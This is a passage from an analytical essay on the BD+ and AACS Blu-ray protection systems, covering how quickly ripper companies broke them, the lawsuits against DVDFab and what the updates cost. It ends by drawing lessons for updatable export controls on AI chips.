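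A developer named Peer conceded in TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD is Back But Don't Call Us Pirates, Developer Says* that AnyDVD had "involuntarily" helped piracy, and compared it to a glass cutter that helps burglars. He argued that people who wanted to play and back up their films had no one else to help them.

SlySoft's closure cost its customers money. AnyDVD stopped accepting SlySoft licences with version 8, released in May 2016, including those sold with free updates for life. RedFox also cut off older versions from its database at the end of that month.

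RedFox lasted until June 2024, when its website and mail server went offline. Several days later, Ink reported in *RedFox AnyStream and AnyDVD potentially shutdown* that there was no sign of enforcement action and no word from the developers. The website has not returned. What is known so far does not justify crediting RedFox's disappearance to AACS LA or BD+.

### The case against DVDFab

AACS LA sued DVDFab's makers in New York on 21 February 2014, the day of the verdict in Antigua. By mid-March, it had won an order against their bank accounts, domain names and social media accounts. The company, based in China, argued that US copyright law did not apply abroad and asked the court to lift the order or limit it to the United States.

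AACS LA responded with evidence that DVDFab's makers were selling similar programs to Americans through new websites, such as TDMore.com and BluFab.com. In March 2015, Judge Vernon Broderick extended the order to cover them, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Court Extends Global Shutdown of DVD Ripping Software* (2015). In the new order, he also warned foreign domain registries and payment companies that they could be liable if they knowingly helped DVDFab's operator, Feng Tao, violate it.

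AACS LA returned to court in May 2016, saying that DVDFab had ignored the order and asking for sanctions, according to TorrentFreak's *DVDFab Has Ignored Court's Shut Down Order, AACS Says*. Tao appealed, and on 3 May 2017 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the extended order in *Advanced Access Content Sys. Licensing Adm'r, LLC v. Tao*. In July 2023, more than nine years after AACS LA filed the suit, a judge awarded it $14.9 million, according to Law360's *Advanced Access Content System Licensing Administrator, LLC v. Shen et al* (2014). It is unclear whether AACS LA has collected any of the money from the company, which is in China.

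AACS LA's cases against SlySoft and DVDFab were both about AACS. Midpage (2017), a legal research service, summarises the DVDFab claim as being about software that circumvents AACS encryption. There was little need to raise BD+, because every BD+ disc also has AACS, and many other discs have AACS alone. Any program that copies a BD+ disc must therefore defeat AACS too, and a court could ban the whole program without considering how it dealt with content code.

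### When studios stopped using BD+

It is unclear when the last new film with BD+ came out, or whether any studio still uses the system. The licensing body, BD+ Technologies, still offers licences to studios and player manufacturers on its website, and the Blu-ray Disc Association's *Content Protection for BD-ROM Version 2* still lists BD+ as one of three protection systems for ordinary Blu-ray.

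The best clue to when BD+ ended comes from a collector who had trouble playing some discs in VLC with MakeMKV's help. In *VLC/MakeMKV Issue Playing BD+ Blu-Ray Discs*, hilldoug750 (2023) wrote that all the affected discs had BD+ and were Fox releases from before Disney bought the studio in March 2019. This is consistent with BD+ having ended by the time of the purchase, but it is one person's collection, and the list covers only the discs that caused problems.

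It is unclear whether Disney ended BD+ after buying Fox in 2019. Fox had been the most committed user of BD+ from the beginning, and had set up BD+ Technologies with Sony and Panasonic in 2006. But the latest generation with public documentation was on a film from 2012, so Fox may already have given up on BD+ or stopped updating it before the purchase.

Disney had earlier shown interest in BD+. When BD+ Technologies (2007) announced that licences were available, Bob Chapek, the head of Disney's home video business, said he was excited about it and that no company could risk leaving its films without full protection. The available evidence does not show whether Disney's purchase removed the last studio that wanted BD+ or came after the decision to stop using it.

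### Ultra HD Blu-ray

By the time of the purchase, the studios also had a newer format, Ultra HD Blu-ray, which has four times as many pixels as ordinary Blu-ray and uses a separate system called AACS2. In a filing with the US Copyright Office, AACS LA said the film industry had insisted on significantly better protection for the new format. AACS LA spent two years designing AACS2 and launched it in September 2015, with its own specifications, licences and security rules. Older players cannot play Ultra HD discs, and manufacturers cannot upgrade them to do so.

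A new format thus let the industry replace the keys, the rules and the players all at once. The industry could not do this with ordinary Blu-ray, because any new protection had to work on players already in people's homes.

Ultra HD discs do not appear to use BD+. AACS LA presents AACS2 as the system that meets the industry's demands for the format, and MakeMKV users discuss Ultra HD discs as a problem of finding AACS keys. However, BD+ Technologies also offers specifications and licences for BD+2. The name resembles AACS2, which suggests that it was meant for Ultra HD, but the company does not explain on its page what BD+2 is for. It may be an option that no studio has used.

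### BD+ and AACS in 2026

Old BD+ discs still have their damaged video and content code, so copying them still requires a program that can handle both. MakeMKV can do this for most of them, but problems still turn up. *BD+ disc copies but does not play* (DLloyd, January 2026) describes a BD+ disc that MakeMKV copied without an error, but the copy would not play. An update had fixed the same problem with an earlier disc from the series.

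Another user doubted that BD+ was to blame, arguing that MakeMKV would then have failed to copy the disc. But a successful copy doesn't rule out BD+, because a program can copy damaged video as easily as undamaged video. SlySoft had added a warning about incomplete repairs in 2009 for this reason. The discussion ended without an answer, and DLloyd did not name the disc, so the thread doesn't show whether studios were still releasing new BD+ titles.

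Most of the current trouble comes from AACS. AACS LA still updates it, and ordinary Blu-rays with version 82 have recently caused problems for MakeMKV. In December 2025, tn1030665 submitted dumps from new discs that the program could not decrypt (*AACS v82 Blu-ray Disc dump submission*). The following month, a buyer of a *Doctor Who* box set found that only the first of its eight discs worked, and only after installing a public database of keys.

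dcoke22 (2026), in *Doctor Who Season 13 US Release*, explained that MakeMKV has to treat these discs much like Ultra HD discs, with a separate key for each. Users can send a dump to MakeMKV's developers, who eventually produce a key that the program downloads automatically, or submit it to the public database, which volunteers maintain. MakeMKV's users had dealt with BD+ in much the same way, by having one person report a disc so that everyone else could copy it.

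New releases can therefore still be a nuisance to copy. In February 2026, RosaliaSchulist complained in *Thinking about quitting buying Blu-rays due to MakeMKV issues* that MakeMKV was too slow to support new discs, and considered switching to digital versions. Another user replied that, apart from brand-new releases, they knew of only one or two discs that the program couldn't handle.

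## How long each version held, and what renewal cost

In April 2008 Nate Lawson, one of the designers of SPDC, suggested judging renewable disc protection by two measures. The survival time, L, runs from the day discs with a new version go on sale to the day someone breaks it. The update interval, T, is the time between one version and the next. If L is shorter than T, some new discs come out already broken, because attackers break the current version before the studio has a replacement.

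For AACS, Lawson estimated L at about minus two to plus two weeks. A negative value means attackers could copy the discs before shops sold them. T seemed to be settling near six months. He thought it was too early to judge BD+, which was reasonable, since SlySoft had removed the first version only a month before.

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) had already described L, the attackers' reaction time, as the key parameter in the contest over AACS. The post argued that if attackers needed only a few weeks to extract keys from each updated player, AACS LA would be nearly as well off leaving the stolen keys valid. Its guess was about three weeks.

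### From two numbers to days of protection

L and T do not directly measure how much protection a film gets, so the simple model below, which is not Lawson's, calculates it. The model assumes that studios release films evenly over time, that every new film carries the newest version, and that a break immediately opens every disc with that version.

Suppose a version holds for two months and studios replace it every six. A film released on the version's first day is protected for two months, one released a month later is protected for one month, and films released in the last four months have no protection. So a third of films are protected at release, for one month on average. Across all films, the average is about 10 days.

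If studios replace the version every month and attackers still need two months to break each one, a new version always appears before the previous one is broken. Every film comes out unbroken and stays protected for one to two months, with an average of 1.5 months.

| Case | Films released unbroken | Average protection per film |
|---|---|---|
| L shorter than T | L/T | L²/(2T) |
| L equal to T or longer | All | L − T/2 |
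| L = 2 months, T = 6 months | One third | About 10 days |
| L = 2 months, T = 1 month | All | 1.5 months |

While L is shorter than T, halving T doubles the average protection, but doubling L quadruples it, because a longer-lasting version protects more films and protects each of them for longer.

Lawson's best case for AACS was an L of two weeks and a T of six months. With those values, about 8 percent of films in the model would come out unbroken, and the average film would be safe for 13 hours. If L is three weeks, as CITP guessed, the average rises to a little over a day. These results support CITP's view that such updates achieved very little.

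The model treats L and T as independent, but studios can rarely shorten T without affecting L. If engineers write new code in one month instead of six, it will probably be more similar to the previous code, so attackers can reuse more of their work. The separate programs for each master in 2009 were an extreme case. Because every edition had new code, T was close to zero and no film came out already broken, but most editions held for only a few days.

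### The BD+ intervals

The next table gives the time from the first known disc with each version to SlySoft's response. Most of the response dates come from release notes collected by VideoHelp. The notes list three "new versions" with no known starting date.

| Discs | On sale | SlySoft's response | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BD+ films | October 2007 | 19 March 2008 | About 5 months |
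| *Hitman* | By 19 March 2008 | 26 March 2008 | At least 1 week |
| *Jumper* | May 2008 | 17 June 2008 | About 2 to 7 weeks |
| Not named | Unknown | 25 July 2008 | Unknown |
| Not named | Unknown | 22 October 2008 | Unknown |
| *Meet Dave* and others | Around 1 November 2008 | 28 to 31 December 2008 | About 8 weeks |
| Not named | Unknown | 13 January 2009 | Unknown |
| *Australia* | 13 February 2009 | 19 March 2009 (partial) | 34 days |
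| The 19 films of summer 2009 | Around mid-June 2009 | 6 July (partial) to 24 July 2009 | About 3 to 6 weeks |
| *Avatar*, US edition | 22 April 2010 | 22 April 2010 | Less than a day |

From October 2007 to June 2009, studios introduced nine versions by this count, or about one every two and a half months, more than twice the rate Lawson gives for AACS. Up to mid-2009, the known survival times of versions after the first ranged from about one to eight weeks, so L was usually shorter than T.

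By a rough estimate, a film released on a random day between 19 March 2008 and 24 July 2009 was protected from AnyDVD HD for about a week on average. The newest discs resisted the program for about 166 of those 492 days, so a film had about a one-in-three chance of being unbroken at release. These figures take the middle of each range and count the three undated versions as zero. If each undated version had held for a month, the average would be closer to ten days.

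Including the first version raises the average to 24 days. That version accounts for more than three quarters of the protected time in this calculation, even though it was probably the easiest to break. It held longer because it was new and because SlySoft decided to wait.

CITP had predicted that the attackers' advantage would grow with every round, because they would keep their tools and experience while the defenders had to invent new tricks. The time each BD+ version held did not shrink steadily. The November 2008 version held longer than the two dated versions before it, and the programs of summer 2009 stopped SlySoft again after months of routine updates. But by the time of *Avatar*, a new program on a major film could fail on its first day.

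### How far to trust the dates

The figure for the first version is the most uncertain. If SlySoft could have released its program in December 2007, as it later claimed, that version held for about two months instead of five, and the average protection for the whole period to July 2009 falls from 24 days to about 8.

SlySoft may have had the basic method even earlier. According to a news report quoted by VideoHelp forum member ntscuser, the company claimed on 30 October 2007 to know how to defeat BD+. But it may have meant only the PowerDVD workaround it released a week later.

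SlySoft's sales calendar may have affected the timing of its release at the end of 2008 too. TechSpot reported that the company had expected to finish its response in February 2009. The program came out in the last four days of 2008, just before SlySoft stopped selling lifetime updates. On 31 December, Doom9's editor told readers about the success and reminded them that it was their last day to buy on the old terms. The timing was very good for sales, but there is no evidence that SlySoft held the program back.

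Start dates are uncertain as well. TechSpot described the version that SlySoft defeated in December as only a month old, while Doom9 dated the first discs to late October or early November, which makes the time it held about twice as long. Doom9's date fits better with SlySoft's own notes, which mention discs it could not handle on 12 November. The start date also matters for the first version. CDRLabs (2008) repeated SlySoft's boast that only eight months had passed since an analyst predicted that BD+ would last ten years, but for three of those months there were no BD+ discs to attack.

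How long a version held also depends on what counts as a break. Bender reported that SlySoft's March 2008 program had problems with several discs. Three weeks later, the release notes listed another fix for BD+ discs that the program had failed to handle. In December 2008 SlySoft was still fixing its removal of what it called "old" BD+ from the Hong Kong and European editions of *Horton Hears a Who*. For owners of those editions, the old version had lasted much longer than the table shows.

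The intervals may also overstate how long each version held, and this error is harder to detect. Someone who defeated BD+ privately could upload the film without selling a program or announcing a method, so the break would not appear in the release notes. The intervals therefore all measure how long customers waited for a public tool, and a skilled copier may have broken a version sooner.

### CSS, AACS and BD+ compared

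CSS had the longest survival time, L, of the three systems. Despite its weak cipher, it lasted between two and three years, from the launch of the DVD to the attacks of November 1999. L therefore depends on how many capable people are trying to break a system, as well as on the system's strength. Studios could not repair CSS, so T was infinite, and the protection on every CSS DVD released since the attacks was already broken at release.

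| System | Survival time | Update interval | New films unbroken on release | What one break opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 2 to 3 years, once | None | None after 1999 | All discs, past and future |
| AACS | −2 to +2 weeks (Lawson, 2008) | About 6 months | At most about 8% | With device keys, every disc so far |
| BD+ | About 1 to 8 weeks (2008–2009) | About 2.5 months | About a third | Discs with the same version, or from 2009 often a single master |

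AACS LA seems to have sped up after Lawson's estimate. SlySoft's notes list support for eight new versions of the media key block between April 2008 and June 2010, or one every 3.8 months on average. The faster pace did little good while L stayed near zero. SlySoft announced support for version 7 on 10 April 2008, for films that went on sale at the end of that month. According to Doom9's editor, the company kept finding new keys, sometimes before the titles they opened had come out.

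The main reason is that attackers can prepare for a key update by holding back other keys that will still work after it. Princeton CITP described how SlySoft had extracted keys from a second player in 2007 and kept them secret until AACS LA revoked the ones already published. An attacker with several sets of keys can release them one at a time, and AACS LA then needs a full update to revoke each set.

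AACS updates that involved software players also gave attackers time to study the new player before the discs that required it went on sale. The players had to receive new keys first so that customers could watch those discs. In 2007, AACS LA announced the updated players in early April, about six weeks before the first discs that required them.

New content code usually arrived only with the disc, so attackers could not prepare for its requests. This explains why BD+ could stop AnyDVD HD for weeks at a time, whereas AACS often could not stop it for even a day.

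Disc production would still have limited a faster schedule. CITP estimated that mastering discs and shipping them to shops takes at least several weeks, whatever the licence allows. The same limit applies to BD+, so if attackers broke a version within a few days, discs with that version would already be in warehouses and on their way to shops.

### Was a few weeks' delay worth having?

The argument that delaying piracy is enough depends on early sales. Independent Security Evaluators gave no figures to support the claim that piracy does most of its damage in the first few weeks after release, and the Forbes report on DVD income suggests a period closer to three months.

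Suppose a film earns 20 percent of its income in each of its first three months. From March 2008 to July 2009, BD+ protected films for an average of one week, which would cover about 5 percent of that film's income. If each version had held for two months and studios had replaced it every month, protection would have covered 30 percent on average.

Sales may be concentrated much more heavily in the first days, which would make a week of protection more valuable, but only for films whose protection was still unbroken at release. If studios released their films evenly over the period, BD+ could not have protected more than about a third of total income, even if every customer bought a film on its first day.

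Studios could benefit more from new code by saving it for their biggest titles. A version that lasts two months protects a film for two months if they are released together, but not at all if the film comes out ten weeks later. The average over all films would then understate the benefit. Fox had a strong incentive to do this with *Avatar*, but the program on the US edition held for less than a day.

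CITP raised a different problem with AACS, which was that each successful attack opened every existing disc. New BD+ versions could not restore protection to old discs either. In July 2009, after almost two years of BD+, only 19 films still resisted copying. A studio that earns most of a film's money soon after release could accept losing protection on its old films if the time needed to break each new version kept good copies of new films away from people who would otherwise have bought the disc.

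That condition is doubtful, because most of the same films also came out on DVD, which was less protected. SlySoft's notes, for example, mention both a Blu-ray and a DVD edition of *Jumper*. BD+ could therefore withhold only the high-definition picture, and only from people who would not accept a DVD copy. DVDs still made up most of the market in late 2008.

Readers discussing IamTheRealMike's report in July 2009 disagreed about how much Blu-ray's better picture mattered. One called the difference striking and well worth the price. Others still bought DVDs because they found the improvement too small or the players too expensive. One reader thought few people would download 30 gigabytes for a single film, but another replied that people who copied Blu-ray films routinely shrank them to between 4 and 8 gigabytes.

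High-definition copies of Fox films were online by January 2008, which also weakens the case that BD+ delayed copying. Wherever they came from, such copies were available for at least part of the five months in the table.

A proper test would take similar films with and without BD+ and compare when the first good copy appeared and how much each film sold in the following weeks. This should have been possible, because in early 2008 only Fox used BD+ and the other studios relied on AACS alone. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

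The studios' choices are the next best evidence, but they are mixed. Fox kept paying for new versions after SlySoft had broken several, and Paramount began using BD+ in 2009, so both presumably thought the delay had some value. But most of the major studios never used BD+, even though their discs had only AACS and SlySoft could often copy them on the day of release.

### What studios and ripper companies paid

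Independent Security Evaluators, a consultancy, expected studios to pay for little more than testing that every player ran the content code correctly, as long as no player model was broken and films could share the code. Code written to recognise or repair a particular model costs more, because someone has to study that model and check that the code doesn't affect any others. The consultancy argued that a studio should compare this cost with that of doing nothing or revoking the whole model.

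By 2009 each master had its own program, so studios had lost most of the saving from shared code. Software could probably generate many of these programs, but a mistake in any of them could leave thousands of buyers with a disc that did not play.

There are no public figures for what studios paid per disc or per film. The fees Kocher's firm had once hoped for come to 5 cents per disc. Blu-ray discs cost about $25 in the United States in late 2008, according to Doom9's editor. If a studio kept half of that, one extra sale for every 250 discs would have covered the fee. A studio could therefore justify BD+ even if it believed the system deterred very little copying.

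The economics were harder for the company that wrote the code. About 30 employees moved to Irdeto with BD+ in 2011. If each cost $150,000 a year, the team cost $4.5 million a year, and covering that at 5 cents per disc would have taken 90 million BD+ discs annually. The real fees and salaries may have been quite different. But the staff had to keep updating the code even when Blu-ray sold badly, because SlySoft kept working to break it.

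Updates can also delay films. According to a CITP post, studios reportedly postponed some releases in 2007 while they waited for the makers of software players to finish their AACS updates. CITP attributed the wait to the need to restructure the software so that attackers could not repeat their earlier work. A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that commercial tools made the restructuring easy and that the slow part was coordinating the studios, player makers and disc factories. BD+ avoided some of this delay because a studio could change the content code without changing the players.

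SlySoft also had to pay its programmers, but it could pass the cost on to customers through its annual subscription. Each new version of BD+ gave customers another reason to renew, so Macrovision's updates helped fund SlySoft's work to break them. If BD+ had stayed broken after March 2008, as CSS did after 1999, a free program might have taken SlySoft's customers.

In September 2009, SlySoft advertised a "dramatic speedup" in decrypting some BD+ discs, which implies that its customers had been waiting a long time for those discs to decrypt, even after the company had solved the protection.

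### What buyers paid

In late 2008, BetaNews reported that the new discs could affect even people who had never copied a disc. SlySoft described similar trouble with *Avatar* in software players in 2010, but did not say how many people were affected or whether standalone players failed too.

IamTheRealMike said in the July 2009 discussion that BD+ closely examined only a player that was known to have been compromised. Once the maker had released secure firmware, the content code would no longer interfere with the player. If so, most owners would never notice BD+, and it would inconvenience only people who owned a compromised model and had not updated it.

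Updating a player was not always easy. Doom9's editor complained that owners of players without a network connection had to download the update to a PC, burn it to a disc and load it into the player. One reader of IamTheRealMike's report wrote that if new protection ever stopped a disc from working in his $300 player, a firmware update would not be good enough.

Early Blu-ray players needed updates for AACS keys and ordinary faults as well as for BD+, so an owner whose disc failed could rarely tell which system was to blame. In May 2007, five months before the first BD+ disc, a reader of CITP's blog found a notice from Warner in a Blu-ray set of the BBC series *Planet Earth*. It advised owners to check for new firmware to get the best viewing experience.

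Player owners could also face costs after the contest between the studios and SlySoft had ended. Another reader of the same blog asked what would happen to AACS players that needed new keys after their manufacturer had closed or left the market. The same problem would arise if a BD+ disc required a firmware repair and nobody was left to write it. The owner could still play old discs but would have to buy another player to watch the new one.

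## What BD+ can and cannot show about updatable controls on AI chips

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and since 2024 researchers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the chips. A regulator who tried this would face much the same problem as a film studio, because the device belongs to someone who may want to break the rules and some of its protections will probably fail after the sale.

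Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the calculations for training and running AI systems. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

### Location checks, licences and firmware

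The mildest proposal is for a chip to show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. Suppose a server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,200 km in that time, and the signal has to make a round trip, so the chip is at most 600 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

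IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank study, found that a version of this check that needs only new software looks feasible and fairly cheap. Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to distinguish neighbouring buildings.

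A stricter proposal would make a chip stop working unless its owner keeps renewing a licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple design:

1. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
2. The chip verifies the signature and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
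3. The chip stores the number in memory that the owner cannot easily change, and subtracts from the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it has another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use them up in just under eight days.

Both proposals depend on firmware, the chip's built-in software. A chip can be designed to start only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and a counter that only goes up can prevent a return to an older version. The manufacturer could then add new limits or repair a flaw after the sale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests firmware that would disable a chip that left its permitted area or detected tampering.

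The licensing idea goes back to two January 2024 reports, one by the research organisation RAND and one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, proposes a hardened security module that would block a chip unless its firmware and licence were up to date. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Petrie thought a firmware-only version could be ready within a year, because Nvidia's H100 chip already seemed to have the necessary features, but conceded that it would be open to physical attacks.

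CNAS compares these controls with the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps and with security chips that prevent cheating in video games. The only precedent Petrie gives is Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, and none of the paper's references is about disc protection. Rohlf (2024), in a sceptical essay, calls the controls very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the broad category of copy protection that includes BD+, but does not mention BD+ itself. The comparison with BD+ below does not come from any of these sources.

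### The law and Nvidia's position in late 2026

Congress is close to requiring location checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification and required them to report any chips that were diverted or tampered with.

House texts gave companies more leeway. The July *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allows regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that it still controls all its chips, or location checks by ping (the delay method). It also lets the Commerce Department approve other mechanisms. A later text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gives the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

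The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, it was likely to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks.

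Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The final defence bill had not appeared by 4 December, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. None of the three mechanisms named in the July 2025 draft would switch a chip off.

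Nvidia has moved closer to location checks while opposing remote shutdown. In August 2025, it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). In March 2026, an industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

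Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates each GPU's location from communication delays and data sent by the servers.

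Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, adds that the records are used in Commerce Department audits, and cites a Bloomberg report that described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. It says the software can locate GPUs, monitor their health and verify their integrity, and does not list disabling them among its uses.

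### Why an owner would install the update

Viewers had a reason to run BD+ updates, because a new film would not play properly without the code on its disc. An AI chip already has everything it needs when it is sold, so its owner gains nothing from an update that only adds restrictions and can keep using the old firmware indefinitely. A regulator can give the owner a reason to update by making permission to use the chip expire. It could then renew that permission only after the chip had sent a signed report showing that it had the new firmware and could no longer load the old version.

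But this works only while the chip's licence check is secure. SlySoft needed a new solution for each new version of BD+, but an owner who defeats the licence check needs nothing more from the regulator and has no reason to install the repair. Petrie also recognises that one flawed firmware release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never install a later one.

The regulator would still have some influence over owners who need something besides the update. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a large cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but not a smuggler, who has no warranty.

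Old devices also matter more for chips than for Blu-ray. A film earns most of its money early, but a chip remains useful for years. If someone permanently removes the controls from a chip one year into a five-year working life, the regulator loses control over four-fifths of the chip's lifetime computing.

### Computing power cannot be copied

BD+ had to stop everyone, because one person with a good copy of a film could supply it to everyone online. By contrast, removing the controls from one GPU frees only that GPU, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to remove the controls from each of them.

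Partial success is therefore worth much more for chips than for films. A control that disabled 8,000 of those 10,000 chips would leave the smuggler with only a fifth of the computing power, whereas file sharers would still have had the film if BD+ had stopped 80 percent of the people who tried to copy it. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the value of partial success when it describes firmware controls as a way to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, without aiming for perfect security.

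The advantage is smaller if a break costs almost nothing to repeat. Rohlf argues that the cost of defeating the controls should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Suppose an attacker spends $3 million on finding a break and applies it to 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each:

| | A flaw that software can exploit | A break that needs physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the break | $3 million | $3 million |
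| Work on each chip | Almost nothing | $5,000 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | About $3 million | $53 million |
| Cost per chip | About $300 | $5,300 |
| If the work ruins one chip in five | Does not apply | Another $60 million in lost chips |

The first column shows a class compromise, like a Blu-ray player model that anyone can open with the same method. The physical break in the second column costs more than a third of what the chips are worth, counting the chips it ruins. Petrie therefore prioritizes blocking attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

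People can still copy the products of computing, such as trained AI models. Someone who trains a model on uncontrolled chips can share the file as easily as a film. People can also rent a chip's computing power from another country. A GPU in Malaysia may pass every location check while a customer in China uses it. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to address this, and Nvidia said it would apply them worldwide.

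### What protected hardware changes

The Doom9 group built its emulator by recording how a software player on a PC behaved. Makers of AI chips can keep a key inside the chip and use it to reject altered firmware before anything else runs. They also control the design of every unit, while studios had to support players from many manufacturers, including software players that ran without protected hardware.

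An attacker also gains less by imitating an AI chip than by imitating a Blu-ray player. The Doom9 emulator could play a film as well as a licensed player, but software that imitates an AI chip does not provide the chip's computing power. At most, it could mislead whoever collects the chip's reports. An emulator is therefore a greater danger to location checks, which rely on those reports, than to a licence enforced inside the chip.

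A determined owner may still be able to defeat protected hardware. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip, and recommends matching the protection to how hostile the setting is. It suggests chips that show lasting signs of tampering for places inspectors can visit, and chips that resist tampering for less accessible places. Rohlf adds that the protected areas of existing processors have often had software flaws, and that a state able to buy many chips can usually overcome physical defences.

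We therefore cannot use BD+ to estimate how long protected chips would last. The weeks-long survival times of 2008 and 2009 are for a system that attackers could study on an ordinary PC. A well-built chip might resist attack for years, but a flaw in widely used firmware might let attackers compromise thousands of chips in a day.

Protected hardware does not remove the conflict of interest that weakened DVD players. A chip company earns money from exports, while the government bears most of the harm if the controls fail. CNAS proposes giving companies access to export markets as a reward for better security. Petrie recommends reviews by people with no ties to the manufacturers and rewards for researchers who report flaws, with the manufacturers paying if the law allows.

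### Opponents who have no reason to announce a break

SlySoft was a small company that had to advertise each break to sell its program. States may attack chip controls, and they can afford better equipment and more specialists than SlySoft could. Rohlf also expects states to target the chip maker's source code and its engineers' computers, and to exploit any flaw they find.

A state that circumvented the controls on its AI chips would gain nothing by announcing it, so the regulator might go on trusting them for months while thousands of chips ran without restriction. When BD+ was broken, the break was public, so anyone could see how long the security code had lasted. A regulator may not know when chip controls are broken, in which case it could not tell whether its updates were keeping up.

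Suppose a flaw lets owners use a chip in a forbidden way but leaves the licence check intact. The exposure then lasts for up to:

time to notice the break + time to prepare the repair + time left on the current licence

If these take 10, 20 and 30 days, the flaw is closed after 60 days at most. If the regulator takes a year to notice the flaw, the total rises to 415 days, and even an instant repair would only reduce it to 395.

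### Requirements that survive the differences

The chip's designers should therefore decide, before they sell it, how they will discover breaks. Petrie proposes unannounced inspections and rewards for researchers, and CNAS proposes a public prize for finding security flaws in today's chips. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Inspections can find missing or altered chips even when every electronic report looks normal.

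A regulator also needs a way to recover that does not rely on the part that has failed. If the licence check is the only way to deliver repairs, breaking it blocks the repairs too. Someone who stole the regulator's private signing key could write valid licences for any chip, so the manufacturer would also need a separate and equally well-protected way to replace that key.

Updates also have to come out faster than attackers break them, and BD+ updates seldom did. For chips, the time between updates depends partly on how long each licence lasts, and the hardware may limit how short that can be. Petrie notes that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in the permanent memory that would record used licences. If each licence uses one bit and 50 are available, licences for a chip with a five-year life would have to last more than five weeks on average. A chip could avoid this limit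 by requesting new permission each time it starts, but it would then depend on a prompt reply from the regulator.

Short licences help only if owners cannot save them up. Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more. Updating quickly is also risky, because a hasty update could stop a data centre. Frequent change is not enough by itself, as the separate BD+ programs of 2009 showed, because a repair has to remove the weakness that the attacker used.

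Finally, a regulator should rely on a device's report about itself only if protected hardware backs it, because a correct signature proves only that the sender has access to a key, as in BD+. The delay in a location check is better evidence than an ordinary status report, because an owner cannot make a signal travel faster than light. But the check locates only the device that holds the key, so it works only if the key never leaves the chip. The same caution applies to one of the easier options in the July 2025 draft, under which a company certifies that it still has all its chips.

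### The update channel as a power and a target

Whoever can change a chip's firmware or withhold its licence has power over every machine that contains the chip. Nvidia objects that such a mechanism would give hackers a way in. Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because a government could use the mechanism in a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* argues from the history of DRM, which it blames for tying customers to one supplier, concentrating markets and making products obsolete.

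No studio is known to have used BD+ native code to disable a player. But this is weak reassurance, because a studio had little to gain from doing so, while a government might gain a great deal from stopping a rival's data centres.

CNAS replies that the controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Under its proposal, the owner would prove specific facts about the chip's use without revealing sensitive data, and the licence would work much like one for commercial software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, similarly argues that location checks would protect privacy and let the United States approve more exports, because officials would have less reason to fear smuggling.

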